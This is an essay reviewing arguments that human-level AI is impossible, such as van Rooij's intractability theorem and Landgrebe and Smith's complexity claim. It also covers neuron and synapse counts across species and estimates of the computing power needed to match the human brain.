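### The theorem about learning from human behaviour

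Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that people might show in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a kind of computation, so she knows that a suitable program exists.

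Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves appropriately in new situations slightly more often than chance. Suppose there are 256 possible behaviours and people would show any of four of them in a given situation. Picking at random then succeeds about 1.56% of the time. Her program has to beat this by a margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of their size. If a situation takes n = 100 binary digits to describe and the margin is 1/n², a success rate of about 1.57% is enough. Her method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so is not negligible either.

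The proof that even this is intractable uses a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each consist of a string of n binary digits and a label, 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the solver has to determine which is true.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. Its two cases are very different, but they can be hard to tell apart. If someone produced the labels with a secret encryption key, a short program containing the key would get every label right, but the labels would look random to anyone without the key.

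Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose a fast learning method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
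5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara showed to be intractable. So M cannot exist.

Step 4 works because M would probably find a better-than-chance program if a perfect one existed, and in the other case no better-than-chance program exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that systems which look human-like are "decoys". They also think building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help. If engineers could easily learn the pieces and put them together, they would have an easy way to learn the whole, which the theorem rules out. Van Rooij went further in a press release reproduced in ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, calling human-level AI "impossible", though the paper accepts that it is possible in principle.

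### What the proof leaves out

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the proof conflates two things it calls D. D starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it becomes any distribution whose examples a fast program could generate. Step 2 needs this change because it gives M labels that may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well could fail on encrypted labels, and there would then be no contradiction.

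Intractability is normally a statement about the worst case, so a particular case, or a family of cases with shared structure, may still be easy. Opening an arbitrary 100-switch lock is hopeless, but if a factory always makes locks that open with exactly two switches on, there are only 4,950 settings to try. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar.

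Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines can already learn. Every step still holds if one replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. Learning to label those photographs would then be intractable, yet neural networks have done it successfully since 2012. The same proof would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

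Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that photographs are a narrow domain, whereas human thought deals with an unlimited range of situations. But an unlimited domain can still be easy to handle. For example, a few lines of code can work out any of the infinitely many sums people could write down.

I think Guerzhoy's objection succeeds.

The proof shows that no fast method can learn every distribution that a fast program could generate. This is much less surprising than the claim about human minds, because computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples. The requirement to learn every distribution also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's perfect data make her task easier than a real engineer's. Her data are better, but her method must cope with distributions that no real engineer would ever face.

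A system can make many errors and still meet the theorem's standard for success, which is only to beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even this standard, because they make many errors that people would not. But a random string of 200 letters is almost never a sensible answer to a question, so a chatbot that usually answers sensibly beats chance enormously. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that such systems will be wrong in "exponentially many situations", but even a very accurate system would be. With situations of 100 binary digits, a system that is right 99% of the time is still wrong in about 10²⁸ of them. The theorem also does not give a size of situation at which learning becomes infeasible, since it describes only how the difficulty grows.

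The closest that van Rooij or her co-authors come to an answer is her remark, which Guerzhoy cites, that the proof does not allow completely arbitrary distributions, only those that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows gibberish that no person would produce, and the outputs of cryptographic functions. In a later article, van Rooij and Guest repeat that AI systems are decoys and cannot scale up to human cognition, but they give no argument in the main text that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

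Repairing the proof would be difficult, because someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn. Some human behaviour is hard to learn, such as encrypting messages by hand with a secret key, but other people can't predict the result without the key either, so failing to predict it would not make a machine less than human-level. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others. Networks designed for images learn from photographs easily because their bias suits photographs. Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, reports that van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and a suitable bias is such an assumption.

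Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that learning can achieve human-level AI. Human behaviour might still be too hard to learn, or engineers might never find the right bias.

### Evolution and childhood as counterexamples

Brains exist, so some process made them with the resources of one planet. This is hard to reconcile with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that creating human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

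Evolution does not contradict the theorem itself. Dr. Ingenia has to match whatever distribution she is given, but evolution had no target, and any animal that survived and reproduced was good enough. Its success also sets only a loose upper limit on the resources needed to make a mind, because it took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms. The main text of van Rooij and colleagues' paper does not address this objection and mentions evolution only in passing, citing earlier work as an example of using complexity theory to test claims about what could evolve.

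Children are a better counterexample, because their situation is closer to Dr. Ingenia's. A child watches people behave in various situations, and within about twenty years she behaves like a person in situations she has never met, despite having far worse data than Dr. Ingenia. So at least one kind of learner can learn human behaviour in a feasible amount of time, which is strong evidence that the distribution is not like encrypted labels.

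A defender of the theorem can answer that the child starts with a human brain, and that finding such a good starting point is the hard part. That may be true, but the paper makes a different claim, and the theorem does not support this one. Engineers might also find a different starting point that works, as they did with images.

### The brain as a system that no model can capture

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), now in its second edition, the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that an AI equal to human intelligence is impossible "for mathematical reasons". The abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers and their work, gives two premises. The first is that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system. The second is that nobody can model such systems mathematically in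 a way that lets them run inside a computer.

The second premise has some merit, because many complex systems, perhaps including brains, are chaotic and so impossible to predict for long. Even a simple rule can show how quickly prediction fails. Repeatedly replacing a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) produces a sequence. If two such sequences start from numbers that differ by one part in ten billion, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about 33 steps the sequences no longer resemble each other.

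But a machine can perform like a system without predicting it. For almost any starting value, both sequences spend about half their time above 0.5, and they have the same averages and typical patterns. The second sequence is useless as a forecast of the first, but it is a good example of the same kind of sequence. Similarly, no one can predict exactly what a colleague will say tomorrow, but another person can often do the colleague's job. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being able to predict her moves.

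Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply than insisting on exact prediction, which is that the rule in the example never changes, while a brain's history keeps changing how it works. According to *Show Notes for Episode 3*, Landgrebe emphasises this in a podcast interview, arguing that history and irreversible processes shape living systems. He grants that language models absorb the surface regularities of language, but thinks they fail to grasp meaning in open contexts. If the future differs from the past in ways that cannot be learned from past data, a system trained on that data will make mistakes.

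This is a real problem for learning systems, but people also have only past experience to learn from, and they often cope with new situations by applying what they know or learning something new. Researchers can test whether a machine can do this well enough, but the answer does not follow from the mathematics of complex systems.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport raises a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a response to the book's first edition. He says that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that a perfect model of the brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could do better. He also argues that a general AI has to do what a brain does, which doesn't require recreating one.

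The argument also assumes that builders need a mathematical model of the thing they want to build. Machine learning researchers write a training procedure rather than equations for how people use language, and the procedure produces a network whose workings they understand only partly. Evolution produced brains without any model. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that evolution worked with living matter, not computers, but then they would need to explain why only living matter could produce a human-level mind, and unpredictability doesn't explain that.

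### What follows for copying a brain

The theorem applies only to learning from behaviour. Dr. Ingenia sees what people do in various situations but not what happens inside their heads. Someone copying a brain can scan its wiring and record from its cells, and so does not have to search through all the programs that might produce the same behaviour. Even apart from Guerzhoy's objection, van Rooij and colleagues go beyond what they set out to prove when they conclude that remaking human-like minds is intractable in general.

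In a related result that bears more directly on copying a mind, Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in *How Hard Is Cognitive Science?* (2021) that inferring the processes behind observed behaviour would remain intractable even with complete and error-free data, as *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) explains. This would be a problem for anyone hoping to reconstruct a mind from recordings of what a person says and does. It is less of a problem for brain emulation, because measurements inside the brain rule out many processes that would fit the behaviour equally well, but emulation still faces another hard inference problem, the structure-to-function problem.

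Landgrebe and Smith's argument bears much more directly on copying, because an emulation is a mathematical model of a brain running on a computer, which they say is impossible. Chaos alone doesn't rule out emulation if the model only has to stay within the brain's own noise, as Sandberg and Bostrom propose. But emulation also depends on scale separation, which allows the brain to be modeled at one scale without simulating all the detail below it. The more serious possibility is that the brain lacks this separation. Landgrebe and Smith would then be right about copying in practice, but only because of a fact about brains that experiments have to establish.

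## What neuron counts say about intelligence

None of these arguments shows how large a machine would need to be to reach human-level ability. People who estimate this usually start from the human brain's 86 billion neurons, assuming that intelligence depends on neuron count. Comparisons between species and between people test that assumption.

### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

Neurons are much denser in some parts of the brain than in others, so a count from a few thin slices can be badly wrong. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a method, the isotropic fractionator, that avoids this problem by turning the tissue into an even liquid. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, describe the steps:

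1. Cut the brain into small blocks.
2. Grind each block in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei counts cells.
3. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope.
4. Multiply up to the full volume of liquid.
5. Add an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of neurons, and find what share of at least 500 nuclei carry it.

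Suppose a block yields 20 millilitres of liquid, and samples of 100 nanolitres contain 100 nuclei on average. That makes a million nuclei per millilitre, or 20 million in the block. If 10% of them carry NeuN, the block contained 2 million neurons. A few types of neuron lack NeuN, but *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats them as too rare to affect the totals.

Until 2009, textbooks usually gave the number of neurons in the human brain as 100 billion, a figure with no clear source. That year, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. Another 69 billion were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps coordinate movement.

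Four brains is a very small sample. The Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out from the published average and range that the individual counts must have been about 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion. He then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average man:

mean ± t × s/√n

Here s is the standard deviation of the counts, n is the number of brains, and t is a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. With a mean of 86.1 billion, s = 8.1 billion, n = 4 and t = 3.18, the interval runs from 73 to 99 billion. Lent's group had used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84, and those counts give an interval of 61 to 73 billion.

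Nobody knows why the two studies differ so much. The women's brains were lighter, but among the five women a heavier brain did not mean more neurons. Age or small differences in laboratory procedure might also have contributed. Lent (2025) defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. He stressed how hard it is to study human brains after death, though he too advised using such estimates cautiously. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld, another expert on cell counting, replied that no two brains are alike and that it would be absurd to claim that everyone has exactly 86 billion neurons.

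The dispute hardly matters for hardware forecasts, which can tolerate far larger errors. The variation in cortical neuron counts is more interesting. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of adults, with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion cortical neurons. In each study, the highest individual count was at least twice the lowest.

### Elephants, whales and crows

The total number of neurons in a brain does not determine intelligence, or elephants would be far ahead of people. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, but nearly all were in the cerebellum. The review *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* puts the elephant's cortex at 5.6 billion neurons, a third of the human number, although the elephant's cortex has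 twice the volume. It also reports that elephants do worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors.

| Neurons, in billions | Cortex | Cerebellum | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 | 69 | 86 |
| African elephant | 5.6 | 251 | 257 |
| Northern minke whale | 3.2 | 54 | 57 |

Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cortex is what matters for intelligence. Whales used to be the hardest case for this view, because older studies estimated that the pilot whale had more than 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the human number. Those studies used stereology, in which researchers count the neurons inside small frames placed on thin slices of brain tissue and scale up. The same method had produced an estimate of 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, four times the new figure.

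Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, a group that includes Herculano-Houzel, think the older counts sampled far too little tissue. The minke whale study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, so each neuron counted represented about 60 million, which is a good reason to distrust the result. The new count also has a weakness, because it comes from half the brain of a single whale. But the two studies roughly agree on the number of cells that are not neurons, so the dissolving method is less likely to have failed badly. Nobody has yet dissolved a pilot whale's brain, so the group's figure of about 3 billion neurons in its cortex is a prediction.

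The prediction relies on how the mass of the cortex scales across species with its number of neurons, N. Mass rises roughly as N^1.58 in mammals other than primates, but only as N^1.09 in primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore require about 38 times as much cortex in most mammals and about 12 times as much in primates. A primate cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would contain about 36 billion neurons. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, which is why Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, calls it a "linearly scaled-up primate brain".

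Birds both support and complicate her view. They have no layered cortex, but a region called the pallium does similar work. *Bird brains* reports that in 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds, including crows, have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size. Their neurons are small and tightly packed, and an unusually large share are in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. These findings help explain how crows, whose brains weigh only a few grams, can rival some primates in intelligence.

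*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens performed about as well as great apes on cognitive tests, which is hard to explain by neuron counts alone. By Olkowicz's count, a raven's pallium has about 1.2 billion neurons. The cortex of a gorilla or an orangutan has about 8 billion. Either the tests are too coarse to detect what the apes gain from nearly seven times as many neurons, or the count leaves out something important.

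### What the critics would measure instead

Herculano-Houzel's strongest evidence is that the number of cortical neurons rises with cognitive ability across primates and across birds. In 2023 she went much further, estimating from fossil skulls how many forebrain neurons *Tyrannosaurus rex* had and arguing that it shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes.

Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, accept that neuron counts and ability are related, but think the relation is too noisy for inferences of this kind. Species that share a recent ancestor resemble each other in many ways, so comparing twenty monkey species provides much less evidence than comparing twenty unrelated species would. They know of only one study that used measured neuron counts and corrected for shared ancestry. It found that how often wild birds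 invent new ways of feeding is linked to both their absolute number of neurons and their number relative to body size.

They also point out that body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in forebrain neuron counts among mammals, and about 90% among primates. A large animal may need many neurons just to run its body. This is a fair reason for caution about dinosaurs, but it explains human abilities less convincingly. The comparisons use logarithmic scales, on which a twofold difference looks small, and a gorilla weighs more than a person but has about half as many cortical neurons. Caspar and colleagues had earlier cited the high whale counts against Herculano-Houzel, but withdrew that argument after the new minke whale count.

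Other researchers combine the neuron count with other measures. In 2016 Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth argued that intelligence among mammals best fits a combination of the number of cortical neurons, how densely they are packed, how far apart they are, and how fast signals travel between them. Signals take longer to cross a large, sparse cortex, which would put whales and elephants at a disadvantage and help crows, whose brains are small and dense.

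Neuron density alone is a poor guide to an animal's intelligence, though. *Of mice and men* gives about 137,600 neurons per cubic millimetre in one part of the mouse cortex and only 25,700 in the same part of the human cortex. The cube root of that ratio puts neighbouring neurons about 1.7 times as far apart in people, yet people are better at nearly everything that counts as thinking. Short distances can help only if there are enough neurons to connect and the connections are useful.

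### Differences between people

If more neurons make a species more intelligent, they might do the same for an individual. Researchers count neurons by dissolving brain tissue, which they can't do with living people, so they compare test scores with brain volume from scans instead. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would be expected to score 3.6 points above average on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15.

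The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because Pietschnig's team found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished. In a 2019 study of more than 13,000 people, Gideon Nave and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and found a correlation of 0.19, so the effect seems to be real but small.

Brain volume also gives only indirect evidence about neurons. A larger brain may have more cells of other kinds, or more wiring, and Goriely notes that nobody has established how brain volume relates to neuron number in people. Researchers can count the neurons in animal experiments, but the results conflict. Caspar and colleagues cite work on guppies bred for different brain sizes that supports a link between neuron number and ability, and work on laboratory mice that found no link.

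People born without a cerebellum provide a much stronger test of whether intelligence depends on the total number of neurons, because the cerebellum contains about four-fifths of a typical person's neurons. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who had no cerebellum. Other people could not understand her speech until she was six, and she did not walk unaided until she was seven. As an adult she walked unsteadily and slurred her words, but her intellectual impairment was mild, and she was married with a daughter.

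Neurons in the cerebellum may still contribute to thought. If a brain develops without a cerebellum, other regions may take over some of its work, and damage to the cerebellum in adults can impair planning and language as well as movement. But the case makes it very hard to believe that human-level ability requires 86 billion neurons. A simple count also gives the same weight to neurons with very different numbers of inputs. Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, tiny cells with only about four inputs each, whereas a typical large neuron in the cortex has thousands.

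### Counting connections instead

An obvious alternative to counting neurons is to count synapses. Scientific American reports about 100 trillion in the human brain, compared with 50 million among the 139,000 neurons of a fruit fly. That is roughly 1,200 synapses per neuron in people and 360 in the fly, which fits the idea that more intelligent brains have more connections per neuron.

More intelligent mammals do not necessarily have more connections per neuron. In 2021 Gregg Wildenberg and colleagues used electron microscopes to reconstruct 15,748 synapses in the visual cortex of mice and macaque monkeys. The monkeys' neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar neurons in the mice. The researchers also trained artificial networks on several tasks while penalising them for creating and maintaining connections. As these networks grew, each unit ended up with fewer connections,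 so an efficient large network may be sparsely wired.

The result covers only one layer of one visual area and may not hold for the whole cortex. Anatomists have found that monkey neurons towards the front of the cortex receive many more synapses than those in this visual area. A monkey's cortex also has more synapses in total than a mouse's, because it has so many more neurons. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that each primate neuron is more capable because it has more inputs.

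Differences in the type of connection may matter more. *Of mice and men* puts the share of interneurons, inhibitory cells that act mostly on their neighbours, at 30% in the human cortex and 12% in the mouse. In 2022 Sahil Loomba and colleagues also found a much larger share of interneurons in people. They found that the interneurons formed a larger network among themselves, without a matching increase in inhibition of the excitatory cells. Counting synapses would not reveal this change, because it concerns which cells connect to which.

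### Why parameters are not synapses

Similar problems arise when people compare brains with artificial neural networks. An artificial "neuron" multiplies each input by a number, adds the results and applies a simple formula to the sum. Those multipliers, and a few other numbers that training adjusts, are the network's parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, twice the number of neurons in a human brain but less than a five-hundredth of the number of synapses. Whether it looks larger or smaller than a brain therefore depends on the comparison.

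Parameters are more like synapses than neurons, since a parameter usually sets the strength of a connection. But the two counts still aren't equivalent, because a network can use one parameter in many places. For example, a network that looks for edges in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can apply a single filter of nine parameters at about 50,000 positions, so those nine parameters set the strength of about 450,000 connections. Language models also reuse their parameters, applying the same ones to every word they process. An eye and brain can't reuse a synapse in this way, so each part of the visual field needs its own.

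In other respects, a synapse is more complicated than a parameter. A parameter normally stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse can strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second depending on its recent activity. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain models represent synapses with anything from a single fixed number to rules that depend on the history of spikes. Models with such rules need several numbers for each synapse, so 100 trillion synapses could require well over 100 trillion parameters.

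But a synapse may also store less than a parameter does. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, that a synapse has about 26 distinguishable strengths. That amounts to 4.7 bits, whereas AI developers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits. These differences have opposite effects on the comparison, and nobody knows their net effect. There is probably no fixed number of parameters equivalent to a synapse, because the number would depend on what the network is doing. Converting synapses into FLOP/s requires further assumptions about how much of their behaviour matters.

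### The search for a threshold

Counts of cortical neurons put many mammals in a plausible order of intelligence, with people at about 16 billion, gorillas and orangutans at 8 billion, and elephants and whales below them. This order does not by itself establish that human-level thought begins somewhere between 8 and 16 billion neurons.

The human data make it difficult to defend a neuron threshold for human intelligence. In one of the three studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the lowest human count was 7.2 billion cortical neurons, fewer than the estimate for a gorilla. The studies used different methods, and part of the spread is probably measurement error, but the counts for people and apes may well overlap. If they do, no count separates the two groups, and the difference in intelligence has to come partly from learning and how the neurons connect.

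The number of neurons or parameters in a system limits what it can learn but does not determine what it has learned. Newborn babies already have most of the cortical neurons they will ever have, yet they cannot speak, plan or do arithmetic. Similarly, an artificial network has as many parameters before training as after it, but its output before training is noise.

Neuron counts can still help estimate the work of copying a human brain, which would mean mapping and modeling some 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They are far less useful for designing a mind that isn't a copy, because it might need many more or many fewer parts than a brain.

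## How much computing power the brain's work would take

Estimating the FLOP/s needed to match the brain requires knowing how many neurons and synapses it has, how often each one acts, and how many operations it takes to reproduce what each one does. Carlsmith (2020) worked through this problem at length in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He is a philosopher by training, so he consulted more than 30 experts.

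Joseph Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right program. He compared himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and studies the only existing one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Estimates based on the brain likewise suggest how much computing power would be enough, though less might also do.

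Carlsmith considers four methods, which start from the brain's mechanisms, its functions, the physical limits on computing, and its capacity for communication:

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Function | Moravec's figure for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Function | Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
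| Function | Neural networks that classify images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limits | The brain's energy supply | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. It puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at less than 10%.

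### Counting spikes

The mechanistic method carries the most weight with Carlsmith. A process inside a cell can affect how well a person does a task only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out the rest of the cell. Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the basic formula is:

synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

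| | Synapses | Spikes per second | FLOP per spike | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| High | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

Spikes use a lot of energy, which helps explain why the spike rates are so low when some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he put the actual average in the cortex at 0.16. Experiments may overstate the average because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Some experts Carlsmith consulted still preferred rates of up to 10, which would raise his top figure to 10¹⁸.

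Most of the gap between his central figure and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ comes from the spike rate. Kurzweil allowed 200 calculations a second for each of 100 trillion connections. With one spike a second and one operation per spike, the same connections need only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

In the simplest model, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition. At a real synapse, the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimates that modeling this takes 40 operations. An allowance of 100 operations leaves room for other complications, such as the role of chance in whether a synapse releases neurotransmitter.

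The formula counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived, makes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. The point-neuron calculation for Searle's water pipes assumed this kind of constant updating, which is why its total was so high.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Simulating a simple point neuron takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1.2 million. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s per neuron, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

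Many earlier writers used the same formula and got results between about 10¹² and 10¹⁷. Their rough agreement is weak evidence. As Carlsmith points out, the estimates differ mainly in the synapse counts and spike rates they assume, so if counting spikes is the wrong approach, all of them are wrong.

### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec based his estimate on what a piece of nervous tissue achieves rather than on what happens inside its neurons. He chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image, because robot vision programs did something similar. In a 1998 version of the argument, he assumed that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. His programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so the retina's work came to 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina,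 so he estimated 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole brain.

Carlsmith finds that the factor for scaling up from the retina to the brain ranges from 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending on whether they are compared by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The table therefore gives a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁵.

Moravec's starting figure is also doubtful, because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light, and can signal that something expected has failed to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for one retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. But researchers didn't design these networks to use as little computation as possible, and Carlsmith is very unsure how they would scale up to the roughly one million cells that send signals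 from the eye. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

Another estimate starts from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture. At ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, that makes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If fully human performance would take 100 times as much, and the brain devotes a thousandth of its capacity to this task, the whole brain would need 10¹⁰ × 100 × 1,000 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the factors of 100 and 1,000 "very made-up", so the result's match with his central estimate does not confirm that estimate.

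### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Ordinary computers erase bits whenever they perform a FLOP, so even an ideal one with the brain's energy supply could not exceed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With present designs for multiplying numbers, the limit would be nearer 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

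This isn't a strict ceiling on what it takes to match a brain, because in theory a system can do a great deal of computation while erasing very few bits. Still, several experts told Carlsmith they were confident the requirement was far lower. He thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed these limits, partly out of deference to those experts and partly because the other methods mostly give smaller numbers.

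The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain does this no better than a V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts compared the brain's traffic with that of eight supercomputers and arrived at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate. They differ by a factor of at least 100, so the method doesn't yet narrow the range much.

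### An estimate from the mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. Their estimates cover both point neurons and neurons with five compartments, which are sections that stand for the cell body and its branches. Multiplying by 86 billion gives a rough human figure:

- 300,000 × 86 billion = 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
- 4,000,000 × 86 billion = 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

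This is only arithmetic, and it assumes that the average human neuron takes as much computing power to simulate as the average mouse neuron. The low end of the result falls within Carlsmith's mechanistic range, and the high end is about three times the top of that range. Both ends are well above his central estimate of 10¹⁵, partly because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's own dynamics, while he estimates only the computing power needed to do the same tasks.

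The mouse figures may also be too low, even for an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out long-term changes at synapses, so the brains in their calculation could not form new memories. They describe the hardware requirements as "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs.

### One neuron, seven layers

The most striking evidence for a much higher number comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They took a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest kinds of neuron in the cortex, fed it random patterns of input, and recorded its voltage and spikes. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict that output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond.

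Their networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. In the 2020 preprint that Carlsmith discusses, a network with seven layers, each with 128 channels that detect different patterns over time, accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. A point neuron corresponds roughly to a single unit in such a network.

Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, a type of ion channel at excitatory synapses. These channels pass much more current if the branch around them is already active, so inputs that arrive close together can strengthen each other. They also stay open for a relatively long time. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer between input and output was enough.

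Carlsmith calculates that if every neuron in the brain needed such a network, the total could be about 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about ten billion FLOP/s per neuron. This total is a million times his central estimate.

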